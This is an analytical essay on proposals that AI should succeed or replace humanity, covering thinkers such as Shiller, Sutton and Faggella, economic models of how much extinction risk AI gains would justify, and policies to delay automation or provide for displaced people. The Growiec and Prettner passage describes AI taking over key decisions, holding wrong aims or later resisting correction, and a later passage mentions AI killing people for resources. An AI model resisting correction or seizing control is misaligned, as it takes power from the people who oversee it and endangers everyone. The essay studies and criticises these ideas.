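*AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea that replacement could be desirable back to the AI researchers Hans Moravec, in 1988, and Marvin Minsky, in 1994. Moravec called the machines humanity's children. He argued that a person is a pattern, and that machines can inherit such patterns and develop them further than flesh allows. He concluded that when our "artificial progeny" (his phrase, quoted in The New Atlantis) take over, the result will not be oblivion. He imagined their civilisation spreading out from the Sun and turning lifeless matter into mind.

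The New Atlantis replies that we can't tell whether such a future would be good. Our lemur-like ancestors couldn't have imagined a good human life, and we probably have more in common with them than our machine descendants would have with us. We also can't count on machines to feel love, curiosity or compassion. This is a good objection to anyone who promises a machine paradise. But if we can't tell, we also can't be sure that the machines' lives would be bad, so the objection supports caution more than outright rejection.

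*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that AI systems are literally our descendants because they inherit a great deal of human culture. In the general theory of natural selection, descendants are later things that inherit features from earlier ones, with or without DNA. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and the essay recommends the same attitude towards AI. Even if the biology is right, what evolution rewards is often a poor guide to what people should do. The essay also favours descendants that do little harm to one's other descendants, and machines that drove out our grandchildren would do badly by that standard.

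### Dietrich's better machines

Dietrich argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that we should build machines, which he calls "Homo sapiens 2.0", and then let them replace us. His first premise is that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species. His second is that many common evils, including child abuse, rape and discrimination, come from our evolved psychology, so education won't cure them. His third is that we could build machines with what is good in us, such as art, science and our best moral theories, but without the urges behind those evils.

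The first premise is broadly right, but one of Dietrich's figures now looks too high. He cites biologists who thought that up to 20 per cent of species could disappear within 30 years. Nineteen years later, recorded extinctions since 1500 amount to less than 1 per cent of assessed species. Many more species are in danger, however, and some vanish before anyone describes them.

The second premise is weaker. Many scientists reject the evolutionary account of rape he relies on, and even evolved tendencies can respond to laws and customs. Murder rates in western Europe have fallen by roughly 90% or more since the late Middle Ages, probably too quickly for genetic change to explain it. The third premise is also questionable, because the same flawed humans would have to build the machines. Machine industry might harm other species at least as much as we do, especially if it overheated the planet.

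Dietrich's critics object that his machines would have no sense of wonder. They argue that the machines would be given a finished scientific picture of the world, without ever having believed that the Sun was a god, and so would produce neither art nor profound science. Dietrich replies that the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists, would be enough to awe them. His reply better explains why the machines might take up philosophy than why they might take up music.

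### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, makes the most careful case. It has four premises.

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Land, energy and effort are finite, and will support better lives if we spend them on artificial creatures instead of humans.
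4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who those generations are.

He concludes that we should arrange our own extinction and leave our resources to the artificial creatures. He rules out force and suicide, and accepts that people may have a right to have children. He suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and that the last humans would have artificial company. He says this would be the "good and decent" thing to do, but doesn't claim that it is a duty.

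Shiller defends the fourth premise by analogy with climate policy. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for people in 2200. But climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so a ruinous policy would lead to different people being born. It wouldn't make any of them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a population with less well-being than another we could have chosen. Shiller thinks that, for the same reason, we should choose machines over humans if the machines would have better lives.

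It seems possible to accept the climate example but reject this last step. We may owe a decent life to whoever comes after us without having to create the best possible population. A couple who expect to have a happy child do nothing wrong by having one, even if they could have given the money they will spend raising the child to another couple whose child would be happier.

Shiller answers three objections to replacing humanity with machines. He argues that if struggle is part of what makes human life valuable, engineers could give machines as much of it as was good for them. Even if medicine could perfect people, they would still need more food and space than machines. And if humanity adds to the world's diversity, a token number of people would be enough to preserve that diversity. This last reply weakens his conclusion, because humanity would not be extinct if a few small communities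 survived.

Shiller's ban on force causes a similar problem. His argument could persuade some people to have fewer children, but communities that kept having large families would eventually offset the decline, so ending the species would probably require coercing the unwilling.

### The view from the universe

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks we should be proud of starting the transition from life to designed entities. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes this transition as the latest stage in the history of the universe, which went from dust and stars to planets and then to life. He says living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas a designer can understand intelligence and improve it. He adds that the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that people shouldn't feel entitled to control the future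 just because they were here first. He thinks we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring, and he wants any change to be voluntary.

Being a new stage of the universe doesn't make something good. In several billion years the Sun will swell and probably destroy Earth, which will also be a major transition. Designers also probably don't understand today's AI systems much better than parents understand their children. Patel objects that kinship guarantees little, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing them power. He would treat AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole life.

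Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, puts more weight on consciousness. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk he gave at an invitation-only symposium in New York. He argues that the capacity for experience and moral value may be the most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is only its present carrier, and that AI might spread it much further and have better experiences than ours, so we should let it. WIRED, in an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that for Faggella a "worthy successor" must be so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

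A machine that felt nothing would fail this test, however intelligent it was, so Faggella's argument doesn't support replacement by just any AI. Vox's objection is that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. That seems right, and it shows that a machine's happiness would not compensate a person who died to make room for it. But conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too, so the objection doesn't show that human lives count for more.

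### What could be lost

People alive now have the most obvious interest in not being replaced. *Against Against Handover* rejects "true successionism", its term for the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests. The essay defends "handoverism", which would give control to AI systems that share human aims, because people might be better off. Shiller and Sutton fit neither description well, since they put no special weight on human interests but want people to accept replacement voluntarily.

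Consent to replacing humanity with machines would be very hard to get, because even a majority who agreed to have no children themselves couldn't consent on behalf of people who want grandchildren.

A second objection appeals to attachment. *Why I am not a successionist* compares humanity to a family. It rejects sterilising or killing relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and takes the same view of humanity as a whole. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. The family comparison seems closer than the one with race or sex, because most of us think parents may favour their own children, though not that they may harm other people's. If so, attachment gives us good reason to keep humanity going, but it wouldn't justify mistreating conscious machines.

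The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is partly to want it to last. Songs, friendships and family celebrations would disappear with the people who take part in them. Machines might have their own equivalents, but people who love a particular tradition don't usually want to replace it, even with a better one.

The successors might also feel nothing. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella reports the British cosmologist's view that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. *Should The Future Be Human?* notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. Shiller himself calls it "very reasonable" to think that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind.

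It is hard to know how to act on that uncertainty. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a future of conscious machines is worth 300, a future of unconscious machines is worth zero, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the machines are conscious. Replacement is worth 120 on average, so someone who maximised the average would accept a 60 per cent chance of a civilisation in which nobody experienced anything. It seems much wiser not to replace people, at least until we understand consciousness better.

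Even conscious machines might spend their time on nothing worthwhile. *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, gives an AI system a reason to study physics, but that some things we value, perhaps including art, don't follow from every goal. The essay also argues that successors should be distinct individuals, and leaves open whether many copies of one model would be more like a nation or a single mind. A comment on *Alignment and succession* warns against reducing value to an abstract quantity, and argues that we should doubt any formula that ranks a uniform cloud of gas as the best possible universe. The commenter adds that someone can favour successors without relying on such a formula.

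### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers distinguish between going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and being extinct, the state afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or premature death, but philosophers disagree about whether being extinct also matters.

On equivalence views, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it, so a painless and voluntary end wouldn't be bad at all. On further-loss views, the end of humanity is also bad because it destroys or prevents something valuable, such as future happiness, science or art. Derek Parfit, who held a view of this kind, thought the difference between a war that killed 99 per cent of people and one that killed everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Pro-extinctionists,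 most of whom still oppose killing, think a world without humans would be better than our continued existence, usually because human life involves so much suffering or does so much damage to nature.

| How humanity ends | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | Very bad | Very bad, and worse if the successors lack value | A terrible process, but a better state afterwards |
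| People freely stop having children | Not bad if nobody suffers | Bad, unless successors preserve what matters | Usually good |
| People freely turn into machines | Not bad if everyone really chooses it | Depends on how much of what matters survives | Depends on whether suffering and damage continue |

The word "freely" is important in the last two rows. A superintelligence might talk everyone out of having children, and whether they chose freely would depend on whether it used honest arguments or manipulation. A couple who want children but can't afford them because machines have bid up rents aren't freely choosing to be childless.

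Voluntary transformation raises the same problem. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which the head of OpenAI says humanity can either merge with digital intelligence or fade away after creating it. The article argues that a full merger would also end our species. The Nation (2026) agrees, because uploaded people would have no bodies, never age and share one another's memories.

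On an equivalence view, the end of the species wouldn't matter if every person chose the change and survived it, though it is doubtful that a copied mind is the same person. Altman also predicts that without a merger, either people will enslave AI or AI will enslave them, and people who upload themselves to avoid slavery aren't choosing very freely. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts human improvement if it is extremely gradual, perhaps because each generation could still recognise the next as its own.

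### The same machines, with and without people

Suppose 100 billion machine minds flourish in each of two possible futures. In the first, the machines have killed all 8 billion humans, and in the second, the humans live alongside them. If each machine life contains 10 units of well-being and each human life contains 5, the machines have a total of 1,000 billion units in either future. Humans add 40 billion in the second, which makes its total 4 per cent higher.

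The second future is better on this count if human lives are worth living and more well-being is better. If killing also wrongs the victims, the gap is far larger than 4 per cent, because the first future began with the murder of 8 billion people. Anyone who values humanity for its own sake will count its extinction as a further loss.

Some premises imply that the world would be better without people once the killing was over. Average well-being is 10 in the first future and about 9.6 in the second, so someone who cared only about the average would prefer the first. A pessimist who thinks human life contains more bad than good would prefer it too.

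The example has the same number of machines in both futures, so it leaves out Shiller's third premise. If the resources people use could instead support another 16 billion machines, those machines would add 160 billion units, four times as much as the people they replaced. The first future would then have the higher total, and if only the total mattered, that could justify the killing. Shiller avoids this conclusion by letting everyone now alive live out their lives. Others may take the conclusion as a sign that the total isn't all that matters.

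The extra machines would also make much less difference to a larger civilisation. If 100 trillion machines were already spread through the solar system, another 16 billion would increase their number by only 0.016 per cent. The choice Shiller assumes between people and flourishing successors may therefore exist only while both have to share Earth.

### What do people think of replacement?

Vox asserts that the average person would find the idea repugnant. That is probably right, but the article cites no poll. Faggella seems to agree that his view is rare. He told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with that.

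People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. A researcher at a major AI company told Vox that he didn't mind if humans failed to survive, because AI systems trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. The symposium's audience was self-selected, and some may have come out of curiosity, so attendance doesn't show how common such opinions are among AI researchers. The AI Impacts figures on extinction don't show this either, because they measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, not whether they would welcome successors.

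Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios journalist who says that top AI executives are pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz suspects the story mostly reflects OpenAI's side, and notes that Jan Leike of Anthropic disavows the idea. Someone who holds this view could still want humanity to survive.

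*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism appeals to AI developers because it relieves an inner conflict. People who fear what they are building can tell themselves that they are on the right side of history. This may help explain why the view spreads, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Fear of death could equally explain why other people reject it.

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States on their attitudes to human extinction in general. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most people and let the rest recover. More considered it uniquely bad when humanity died out through sterilisation instead of killing, or when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.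 People seem to think first about how humanity would go extinct, and much less about what would be missing afterwards.

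## How much risk of extinction would the gains justify?

Full automation could multiply people's incomes, and it might also kill everyone. Economists have tried to work out how large a risk of extinction a person should accept in return for being much richer. People already make smaller choices of this kind when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay. The economists count everything after extinction as worth zero, which leaves out any value machine successors might have.

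### A worked example

Those smaller choices give a rough value for a life. If 10,000 workers each accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for an extra $1,000, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. American government agencies use a similar figure. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) divides this $10 million by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 per year of life. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, so a year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption.

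Now suppose, purely for illustration, that AI will kill everyone with probability p and will otherwise raise everyone's consumption tenfold, immediately and permanently. Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from a year in which she consumes c. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) · u(10c) ≥ u(c)

so the highest acceptable risk is p = 1 − u(c)/u(10c).

The answer depends on how fast extra income loses value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much at 2 and an eighth as much at 3. The usual formulas are

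- risk aversion of 1: u(c) = B + ln c
- risk aversion of 2: u(c) = B − 1/c
- risk aversion of 3: u(c) = B − 1/(2c²)

The constant B makes life better than death. If we measure consumption in units of today's average, c is 1 and the value of a year of life is u(1). Setting u(1) to 6 gives B.

| Risk aversion | B | u(10) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 + 2.303 = 8.303 | 1 − 6/8.303 = 28% |
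| 2 | 7 | 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 | 1 − 6/6.9 = 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 − 0.005 = 6.495 | 1 − 6/6.495 = 8% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, well-being cannot exceed B, however rich a person becomes. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would therefore refuse a 10 per cent chance of death even in exchange for infinite wealth. With logarithmic utility, which is a risk aversion of 1, well-being has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and economists often assume a risk aversion above 1.

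### Jones's two models

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to use a dangerous AI system. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from another 10 per cent. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because a 1 per cent chance of losing it then offsets the 10 per cent gain in consumption.

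In Jones's model, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while people use the technology, and each year carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, they should continue for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance that everybody dies. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because a 2 per cent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 12 per cent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 per cent gain. Jones says the 1 and 2 per cent figures are "completely made up".

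Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. Instead of guessing the risk, he calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live to 100 on average.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
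| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the limits in the first two columns are much lower than in the worked example, mainly because people would get richer even without the gamble. At 2 per cent growth a year, incomes rise tenfold in a little over a century.

Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. A second car is worth less to most people than the first, but another healthy decade may be worth about as much as the one before. Someone who cared only about years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of death if surviving would double the years she had left.

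The last column, however, relies on Jones's strong assumptions that AI would halve the death rate and that medicine would otherwise never lower it. If ordinary research or less dangerous AI could achieve part of that reduction, only the rest would count toward justifying the risk from more dangerous AI.

### How likely do experts think extinction is?

The AI Impacts surveys group extinction with permanent, severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues reported that the median answer in the 2023 round was 10 per cent when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI, and 5 per cent when it didn't. The latest median, also 10 per cent, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have become more worried.

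| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk | 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 19%, including 5 points from superhuman AI |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within about a century | 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | Median 5% or 10%, mean above 10% |
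| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | February 2025 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 9%, including about 8 points from AI |

Individual guesses range much more widely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) collect figures ranging from about 0 per cent (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, at 50 per cent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build the technology.

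None of these numbers is based on past cases, and nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy on extinction. Metaculus users also have an incentive to be optimistic, because points will be worth nothing to them if everyone dies.

If we treat the researchers' median of 10 per cent as the risk of extinction alone, whether that risk is acceptable in Jones's second model depends on what AI does for health. With a risk aversion of 2, the risk is too high even in exchange for infinite consumption, but well within the limit if AI doubles lifespans.

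### When would people refuse to build it?

Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, describes AI that can do all essential work as a "filter" for human civilisation, which will either grow much faster or vanish once such AI arrives. He expects this within one to four decades and thinks extinction is the default unless researchers learn to give AI the right aims. The image is useful because the gains and the danger come from the same technology, but it leaves out cases in which people survive with little influence.

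His later paper with Prettner divides the future more finely, according to four probabilities:

- p1, that such AI arrives
- p2, that it then takes over the important decisions
- p3, that its aims are wrong from the start
- p4, that its aims are right at first but it later resists correction

The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

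For example, probabilities of 90, 50, 10 and 10 per cent would give 4.5 per cent from the first path and about 4 per cent from the second, or 8.6 per cent in total.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways things could go wrong. AI might pursue a goal unrelated to human welfare, or a version of human welfare that omits something essential, such as fresh water. It might be right about what people need but fail to detect that growth was slowly making the planet unliveable. It might also stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it.

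In their account, growth explodes only if AI takes over, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow everything down. People must then choose between keeping control and getting explosive growth. If they could keep control and still get much of the growth, they would have less reason to risk extinction.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what a planner acting for a typical person would do. In their main case, risk aversion is 2, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and well-being counts for 3 per cent less for each year in the future. The planner would refuse to build AI if the risk of immediate extinction was above about one in 100,000. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it was at least 379 years away. If the risk kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build AI.

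Growiec and Prettner's limit of one in 100,000 is thousands of times stricter than Jones's, although both analyses assume the same risk aversion. The difference comes from the value each places on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum needed to survive, and their published figures imply that people start with about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times annual consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. If a year of life were instead worth six times annual consumption, as Jones assumes, the same growth and discount rates would give a limit of about 8 per cent. Hardly anybody behaves as if a year of life were worth $2 billion, so Jones's figure seems much more realistic.

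Another of their results can't be right. They report that the planner would accept a 30 per cent risk of immediate extinction, followed by a 30 per cent risk of later extinction, if the later danger was at least 1,785 years away. But if the limit for immediate extinction is one in 100,000, the first risk alone is far too high, however distant the second is.

With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction, or even certain extinction after 42 years of rapid growth. The planner would accept the latter partly because, at a 3 per cent discount rate, well-being 42 years from now counts for less than a third as much as well-being today.

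### How much should we spend on reducing the risk?

People could also pay to make the technology safer, so they might not have to choose between accepting the risk and giving up the technology. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) again values a life at $10 million. At that value, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000, which is more than a year of American output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

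The right amount to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumes a 1 per cent extinction risk over the next decade, half of which people could eliminate with unlimited spending. He also assumes that spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of that avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. This would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

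Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 per cent, typically because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now.

Growiec and Prettner arrive at even larger amounts. They calculate that, with logarithmic utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in their scenario grows by 30 per cent a year, so people who kept only an eighth of it would be about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, which makes the figure less absurd than it sounds. The first few years would still be very hard, and they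 assume that the money removes the risk completely.

It is unclear how anyone could spend several trillion dollars a year on reducing the risk. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce it is to slow AI down dramatically. If he is right, most of the cost would be lost growth, much as in the pandemic, and only a small part would be research spending. Gans also doubts that AI would kill people in self-defence, because people have little reason to threaten something so valuable to them. But AI could also kill people to take their land and energy.

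Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares Jones's figures with government spending on asteroids, another threat to everyone. She estimates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion to cut about 1.2 in 100,000 from the chance, over ten years, of a disaster that would wipe out its population. With 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values each of the same lives ten years from now.

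People may value preventing extinction less than the combined value of the lives it would save. Chevalier also suggests that voters find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that each country would like others to pay. The last explanation seems especially relevant to AI, because a country that spends heavily on safety protects everyone else for free, and one that slows down may also lose business to its rivals. Low spending on asteroid defense is therefore weak evidence that the lives are worth less, but good evidence that governments won't spend what Jones recommends without an agreement to share the cost.

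### Who gains and who decides?

These calculations use one typical person who receives the average gain and runs the average risk, but real people would gain very different amounts. Suppose AI raises average consumption tenfold, but nine people in ten gain nothing and the tenth consumes 91 times as much as before. With a risk aversion of 2, the nine should accept no risk of extinction, while the tenth should accept up to 14 per cent. A planner who gave everybody equal weight would accept only 1.6 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if everyone shared the gain equally. Since the owners of machines might receive almost all the gains from full automation, a plan for sharing those gains could matter more than their size.

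Poor people also have more to gain from a given percentage increase in consumption. In the worked example with a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept a 26 per cent risk of extinction for a tenfold increase, and someone who consumes twice the average only about 6 per cent. Jones makes the same general point about people in poor countries. But poor people might still reject the gamble, because they might get rich through ordinary growth and have no guarantee of receiving their share of the gains.

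The people who would decide are mostly rich, but they may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner note that the leaders of AI companies succeeded in business partly by taking risks, and may feel that competitors leave them no choice. Growiec adds that one overconfident company could decide for everybody. If ten companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that their system was safe, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one was wrong.

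### Future people and the cost of delay

Jones's spending estimates give no weight to people not yet born. If he counts one future generation as large as the present population, the best level of spending in his main case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output. Counting all future generations equally could make almost any sacrifice worthwhile. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this equal weighting, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They also think governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

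Caring more about the future can make the gamble more attractive. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't affect lifespans. But if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because vast numbers of future people would also live longer. It is hard to trust a method that can justify a 91 per cent chance of extinction for the sake of future generations, who would then probably never exist.

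The gamble can usually be delayed, and Jones points out that it may be best to wait for as long as the risk can still be reduced. If AI would halve the death rate by curing diseases, a year's delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, since about 60 million people die each year. But about 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. A year's delay would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

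## Can the replacement of people be slowed, steered or refused?

A delay can save lives only if people can delay the technology, and some of its developers think people can't, at least not for long. Others propose ways to keep people useful, provide for them once they aren't, keep them in charge of important decisions, or gain time.

### Is full automation inevitable?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, think full automation will come whatever anybody decides. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers in its way.

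Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whoever invents them. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. They also argue that anyone who refuses a very useful technology falls behind. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Firms that only give their workers better tools would therefore lose to firms that replace their workers with machines.

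Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor can't stop a technology by declining to work on it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if governments agreed to stop everyone, because nobody tried to stop aluminium or the telephone. The media scholar Dave Karpf denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that new technologies develop in the directions that make money, and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. The founders of Mechanize also have an interest in their conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to work for them.

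People have in fact held back several technologies.

| Technology | What happened | What made restraint possible |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth, three decades after Dolly the sheep | It offers little quick profit or power, and most people find it repugnant |
| Nuclear power in Germany | The last reactors closed in 2023 | Germany could get electricity from other sources |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of them since a 1987 treaty | A few companies made most of them and could sell substitutes |
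| Early genetic engineering | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed under safety rules after a 1975 conference | Few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public grants |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s | The materials are hard to make, inspectors can look for them, and allies offer protection |

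Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons the real test, since nothing else can do what they do, and many countries built them. They add that Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the United States gave up restricting strong encryption in the 1990s.

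This is a good argument against expecting the whole world to refuse AI forever. No country has given up an advantage as large as the one full automation could bring merely because it was dangerous. But nuclear weapons also show that most countries can go without a powerful technology for eighty years while a few have it. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Even a ten-year delay could be long enough to learn how to make AI safe, or to give everyone a share in the machines.

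Like nuclear weapons, the most advanced AI systems need rare equipment, which makes their development easier to control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and the data centres are too large to hide easily. But a finished AI model is a computer file that a thief can copy. It should therefore be easier to stop companies from building a more capable model than to stop people from using one that already exists.

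Inspection would still matter. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Keeping people useful

*The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, argues that engineers should build machines that help workers instead of imitating them. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks that trying to imitate people has made researchers too unambitious. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then have come from doing things that nobody could do before.

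He also thinks that firms automate too much because they ignore the harm to workers' bargaining power, and because governments tax labour more heavily than machines. Restrepo, with Daron Acemoglu and Andrea Manera, estimated in 2020 that the effective American tax rate was over 25 per cent on labour but about 5 per cent on equipment and software. Suppose a worker will do a job for $50,000 and a machine costs $55,000. Without taxes, a firm would hire the worker. If taxes add 30 per cent to the worker's cost and 5 per cent to the machine's, the worker costs $65,000 and the machine $57,750, so the firm buys the machine even though the machine uses more resources.

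Equal taxes would save that job only while the two costs are close. If the machine's cost fell to $5,000, the government would need a tax of 900 per cent to make it as expensive as the worker. Under complete substitution, a machine could also do the part of the job that the tool was meant to leave to a person.

It is also hard to build machines that only assist workers and never replace them. A model that helps an accountant check a tax return today may be able to prepare the whole return next year, and the company that sells it doesn't control how clients use it.

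Brynjolfsson's proposal would therefore delay the point at which machines can do all human work and do it more cheaply, the first two claims in the argument, but would not prevent it permanently. A country could equalise its taxes on labour and capital without waiting for others, and would probably gain by it, since the present difference encourages wasteful automation. A company could choose to sell only tools that help workers, but a competitor could still sell machines that replace them.

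### Providing for people

Other proposals assume that people will lose their earnings and aim to stop them from also losing the resources they live on, which is the fifth claim. Supporting everyone might eventually take only about 1 per cent of output, so the cost is less of a problem than who controls the money.

**Public ownership.** A government could buy shares in AI companies, or build data centres itself, and pay the profits to its citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A country without data centres of its own could buy shares abroad. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. A country can do this alone if it has money to invest before the shares become too expensive.

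The main weakness is that the income reaches the government first. In 2016 Alaska's governor roughly halved the dividend to help with a budget deficit. Alaskans could vote him out, and he lost office two years later, but people who had already lost their influence might have no way to remove a leader who did the same. A government funded by its own machines would also need taxpayers less, which could make the fourth claim, that people lose their influence, more likely.

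**Capital grants.** The government could instead give each person shares to keep. A 2025 American law provides $1,000 in an investment account for every child born from 2025 to 2028. After 18 years, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 at a 5 per cent annual return and $26,600 at 20 per cent. A shareholder's legal claim to income doesn't depend on each year's budget, so grants protect people from politicians somewhat better than government dividends do.

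The main weakness of share grants is their cost. To give each of 340 million Americans $20,000 a year at a 5 per cent return, the government would have to hand out $400,000 per person, or $136 trillion, which is more than four years of national output. At a 20 per cent return, it would have to hand out $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion. People might also sell their shares or lose them to fraud, so the law might have to forbid sales, as Korinek and Stiglitz propose for land. A rich country could adopt grants alone, but a poor one probably couldn't afford them.

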